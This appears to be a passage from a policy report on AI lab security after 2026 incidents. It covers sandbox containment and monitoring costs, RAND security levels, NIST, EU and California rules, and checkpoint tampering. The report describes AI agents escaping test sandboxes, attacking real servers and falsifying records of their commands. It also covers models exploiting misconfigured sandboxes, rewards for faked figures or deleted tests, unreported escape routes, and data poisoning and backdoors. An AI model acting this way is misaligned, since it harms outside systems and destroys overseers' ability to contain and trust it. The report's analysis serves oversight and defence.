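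To test its outer barrier, OpenAI assumed that the sandbox and the monitoring had already failed and gave agents full control of a server in a copy of the environment. Through its own testing, OpenAI found further weaknesses and responded by contributing security patches to several open-source projects.

The arithmetic treats failures as random, which is too optimistic when the attacker is an AI agent. An agent that finds a flaw can use it repeatedly until someone repairs it, and can share it with other agents. A new service can also introduce a dependency, and a stronger model may find flaws its predecessor missed. A lab therefore can't test its layers once and rely on the percentages afterwards.

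OpenAI is automating these tests with its own models, and it expects models to do most security work soon. Automation makes frequent testing affordable, but if a model found a way out of the environment and didn't report it, the barrier would appear secure. To guard against this, testers could plant known weaknesses and check whether the model reports them. They could also record the model's network traffic from outside the environment.

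### What the changes cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to generate output, although the figure varies a lot between jobs. A lab with a fixed number of GPUs for generating RL attempts would complete about 17% fewer attempts in the same time (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). A run that would otherwise spend 30 days generating attempts would need 36. The percentage increase for training as a whole is smaller, because updating the weights also takes computing power and doesn't need this kind of monitoring.

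The pauses also delayed OpenAI's work. The company stopped RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, then paused for a further 11 days in September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned RL runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until OpenAI moved them to the new environments.

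Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during its spring project, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic meant that it would not stop training altogether. Some of the higher-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier at the end of August.

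Lost realism is harder to measure. People use AI agents to fill in forms, place orders and edit shared documents, and a saved page can't respond to these actions. Labs can instead build working copies of websites. WebArena, an academic project, has a shop, a forum and a site for software developers, all of which researchers can run on their own machines. If the task is to create a code repository, the grader checks whether the repository exists. But someone has to build and maintain each site, and any of them can have broken pages or a faulty grader.

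Offline training could also affect how a model behaves on the real internet. Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because its own reasoning had led it to treat the internet it was using as fake. A model that has practised only on stored pages would have some reason to do the same. No published experiment has tested for this effect, and labs should probably look for it before releasing a model.

A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, proposes shared safety standards.

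### Claims that rest on the companies' word

Most of what the public knows about the rebuilt environments comes from the companies that built them. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped OpenAI check its understanding of the July attack, but OpenAI is the only source for the 35-second stop, the 20% monitoring overhead and the statement that all its frontier RL training is offline. News reports about these measures repeat OpenAI's account.

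The least convincing claim, reported by Kitson, is that OpenAI's monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass its security. OpenAI can verify this only for attempts it has found or staged. It also acknowledges that future models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

Anthropic says it ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none of these cases compromised outside systems. Finding no breakouts is useful evidence but not very strong proof, because Anthropic's first review of its July incidents missed a fourth one.

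Both companies are more believable when they report their own failures, because they have little to gain from doing so. OpenAI admitted that a model got online again in September, and Anthropic said that it had depended on one layer of defence. Anyone can also inspect the patches that OpenAI contributed to open-source software, although these show only that it repaired particular flaws.

An outside tester could check the 35-second figure fairly easily by choosing running jobs at random and timing how long OpenAI takes to stop them. Checking the isolation would require much more access. The tester would need a faithful copy of the environment, permission to disable one layer at a time, and a way to confirm that OpenAI's real training runs use the same configuration.

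## Security levels, official guidance and law

Outsiders can check OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences only with the companies' permission, unless a law gives them the right to do so. The European Commission has had some such rights since August 2026, but lawyers disagree about whether they cover models still in testing. California also has a frontier AI law. Most other official documents are advice. The best-known scale for rating a lab's security deals with the theft of model weights.

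### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a lab could probably stop from stealing its weights. The report sorts attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation.

| Level | Attacker the lab should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
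|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

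*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of RAND's report by the testing firm Irregular, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND estimated which classes of attacker could carry out each attack, then proposed defences for each security level. Around SL3, for example, a lab keeps its weights on a few closely monitored systems and cuts the number of people who can reach them. Defences near the top level include isolated networks and physical limits on how much data can leave the building.

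The dollar figures may soon be out of date. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A criminal group with a capable model might then carry out an attack that RAND expected only from a state, and a lab built for SL3 would be less safe than its rating suggests.

### Work on the fifth level

RAND thought that no lab could reach SL5 in 2024, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies. Nevo's later essay proposes a national programme to reach SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that wants US labs to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

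The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because labs have to plan these well ahead. A new data centre, for example, takes years. The standard's 43 controls adapt NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, to AI infrastructure. Its target date is 2028 or 2029.

Besides theft, the standard's threat model covers inputs that an attacker could use to poison or backdoor a model, and it treats a misaligned model that sabotages research as a kind of insider. The standard is therefore better suited to protecting integrity than the original levels, but its first version is about buildings and hardware, so it can address only part of the problem.

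RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) added five more security levels, for protecting know-how such as training methods. It lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Such theft can lead to a loss of integrity, for example if it reveals how a lab filters its training data.

### What the levels do for integrity

Many of RAND's measures protect weights from changes as well as from copying. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could replace a checkpoint, provided that the lab limits write access as strictly as read access. Staff screening and isolated networks help protect against both tampering and copying.

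Limits on outgoing data help much less against tampering than against theft. If a lab's network let out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 64 days to copy a 64-gigabyte model (32 billion weights at two bytes each). Poisoning needs far less data. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, or very roughly 1.7 megabytes of text. Even if the limit also applied to incoming data, the documents would get through in under three minutes, and a changed line in a grader would take a fraction of a second.

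Encryption has a similar weakness. It stops a thief from reading a stolen checkpoint, but the training job must hold the key, so anyone who controls that job can save altered weights that decrypt normally.

The bigger gap in the RAND levels is that they focus on weights, which are only one of the things a lab has to protect. A lab could make its weights very hard to steal and still train on poisoned data, reward a model for deleting tests, or publish a score from a broken scanner. A high RAND level is good evidence that outsiders will struggle to get in, but much weaker evidence that the developers trained the model they meant to train.

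### What official guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST deals with integrity more directly in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024). This voluntary guidance covers data collection, training, fine-tuning and evaluation.

NIST tells developers to protect training and test data from unauthorised changes and to keep monitoring its integrity. It also says that before using the data, they should look for signs of poisoning and tampering and, if possible, check where it came from.

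Developers should apply least privilege to weights and settings, and store both apart from the data. They should also store reward models (models that score another model's answers in training) separately from that model and the data. NIST suggests they consider preventing all human access to weights.

NIST recommends extra protection for model weights in proportion to the risk, such as hashes, digital signatures and approval by more than one person. Developers should continuously monitor the parts of their environment that hold models or data, and investigate suspicious activity.

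A lab that followed this advice could have caught much of what ByteDance's researchers allege, since monitoring for unauthorised changes should reveal an altered text encoder. The advice would have helped less with Anthropic's flawed RL environments, because a badly written grader will still reward made-up spreadsheet figures even if the lab stores it separately, restricts access to it and records its hash.

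In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It covers split-view poisoning and frontrunning, and adopts several of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed. One is a hash for every item of raw data, which users should check when they download the data.

The agencies also want the person who changes a dataset to sign the new version. They recommend recording changes in an append-only ledger, a log in which people can add entries but not remove them. Together, these measures would show who changed a file and when, unless someone had stolen that person's signing key.

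Their advice on access is less suited to protecting integrity. They tell organisations to classify data by sensitivity and set access controls to match. Public web text isn't sensitive in the usual sense, so it could end up in the least protected category, although changing it might do as much harm as changing private data. A lab would do better to give such data two ratings, one for who may read it and a stricter one for who may alter it.

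The newest general standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, published in December 2025 by ETSI, a European standards body. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, its aims include protection against data poisoning, model manipulation and unauthorised changes. It requires separate environments for development and tuning, with technical controls to enforce the separation. Developers must also publish hashes of the model components they share, and operators must keep logs and be able to restore a known good version after an attack. The standard uses the word "shall" for these requirements, but they bind a company only if a contract or a law refers to them.

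### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

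Each company that signs has to name the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, and then choose measures to match. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the Code requires protection throughout a model's life against "unauthorized releases, access, or theft". Changes to the model are missing from that list, but some of the detailed measures do deal with them:

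- The company keeps a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights.
- Only approved people and software can use those weights, and the company reviews the approvals at least every six months.
- It runs background checks on people who could read or change the weights.
- It puts models in sandboxes so that they can't copy themselves out.
- It checks training data for signs of tampering.

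The last measure, checking for tampering, is very general. Either a quick search for odd phrases or a full set of hashes and source records could satisfy it, but only the second would have much chance of finding subtler poisoning.

The Code also exempts a model from its security measures if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, because a thief has little reason to steal the weaker model, but not for tampering. A backdoor in a bank's assistant can harm the bank's customers even if a better assistant is free online.

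On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

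The law requires each developer to explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by outsiders or its own staff. This covers integrity more clearly than the general commitment in the EU's Code. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers send summaries of their assessments of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They don't have to publish a separate report on a new model until they release it.

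But the law leaves the choice of measures almost entirely to the developer. It also doesn't require an outside audit, and its rules for reporting incidents are narrow. A developer has to report an unauthorised change to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, so one that found a backdoor before anybody was hurt might not have to report it.

A model deceiving its developer to get around controls is also a reportable event if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July incident at OpenAI might qualify, because the agents produced false records of the commands they had run. The law exempts tests designed to bring out this kind of deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so OpenAI could not easily rely on the exemption. It could still dispute how much the risk had increased.

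Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual sales of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion.

OpenAI uses a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of rules. The framework covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. In it, OpenAI also promises that models run in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default". That promise still allows a package service that fetches files from the internet for an agent, the arrangement that failed in July.

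### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that some developers of the most advanced models had received formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the developers. She said the Commission wanted to know how labs prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Companies must answer, and the Commission can fine those that ignore a repeated request.

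The requests also covered containment. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported Virkkunen's fuller description of the requests, whose security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By then, the press had named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Both had already given the Commission documents voluntarily, but its AI Office found the documents insufficient.

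On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission had asked for more detail on the break-ins and on whether they affected any organisations in the EU. Stanciuc dates these requests to October, so the requests may have been a second round. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

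According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission also complains that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Without such reports, a regulator learns about a failed sandbox only when the company or a victim makes it public.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

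Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. The lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). He added that the law's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service.

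Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official, who told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this kind of escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. It has also told Soares that the duty to manage risks starts with a model's large pre-training run and lasts until the company retires the model.

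Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, at least for a model that no one outside the company can use. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it seems OpenAI never put that model on the market.

The Commission has a better case when customers can already use the model. The rest of OpenAI's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If it was on sale in the EU at the time, the exemption for testing before release would not seem to apply. The same question arises for each Claude model in Anthropic's incidents, and the answer may differ between models.

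The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose. That definition fits poorly with a hacking exercise that reached the internet by mistake, even if the company's agent broke into a real server.

Apollo Research argues that, despite the exemption, the Act could also apply once a company uses a system internally or someone in the EU uses the system's output. A lab whose European staff already relied on an unreleased model for their daily work might then have legal duties for that model. Not every test would count as internal use, but testing is becoming harder to distinguish from use as labs increasingly have models write code and build training environments.

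Even if the Commission wins the argument, the official's position would let regulators act only after a break-in. If two labs ran the same test with the same badly configured network, the Act would apply only to the lab whose agent got out and reached Europe. This approach would also miss most failures of integrity during training, such as a faulty grader or a poisoned dataset, because they don't involve an escape. The Commission could address those failures only after release, by asking whether the company had protected the model throughout its development.

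Other laws don't depend on when a model goes on sale. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded that both companies hand over documents about safety incidents. These actions may lead to penalties for harm to outsiders, but they have little to do with whether the models and test results were sound.

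### Write access to checkpoints, document by document

Suppose a researcher with write access to the checkpoint store replaces the latest checkpoint and crashes the training job, so that it restarts from the altered weights. The table compares what a lab should do about such a change under each document.

| Document | What it asks for | Does it apply before release? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
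| RAND's levels | Fewer people and machines with access to weights at higher levels | Yes | The lab, or a tester it hires |
| NIST's profile | Least privilege, monitoring for changes, and hashes or joint approval where the risk justifies them | Yes | Nobody, unless a customer insists |
| US and allied data guidance | Hashes and signed changes for data, with no specific rule for checkpoints | Yes | Nobody, unless a customer insists |
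| European standard | Separate environments, least privilege, a known good version to restore | Yes | An assessor, if a contract requires one |
| EU Code | Approved users only, and background checks on people with write access | Yes, subject to the research exemption | The lab and outside reviewers, then the Commission |
| California's law | A published account of how the lab prevents unauthorised changes | Yes | The attorney general |

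NIST's voluntary advice would give the lab the best chance of catching the researcher, because the altered checkpoint would no longer match its recorded hash. The Code and the California law, which have legal force behind them, would help less, because the researcher could have passed a background check and have a good reason to be on the list of approved users. Neither calls for storage that accepts new checkpoints but refuses to overwrite old ones, although such storage would stop the simplest form of the attack.

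A company can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's framework lists approval by several people and detailed logging among its protections for weights, and says that outside auditors assess its security controls. It doesn't say whether the approval rule covers every change to the weights as well as every copy. If it does, one researcher could not swap the weights alone.

The Commission can evaluate a finished model directly, but that may not reveal what the researcher did, since inspecting the weights can miss a well-made backdoor. Its power to demand documents is more useful here. It could ask for the hash that the training system recorded when it saved each checkpoint and the hash of the file that the job loaded when it restarted, then compare them. This would work only if the lab had recorded both hashes.
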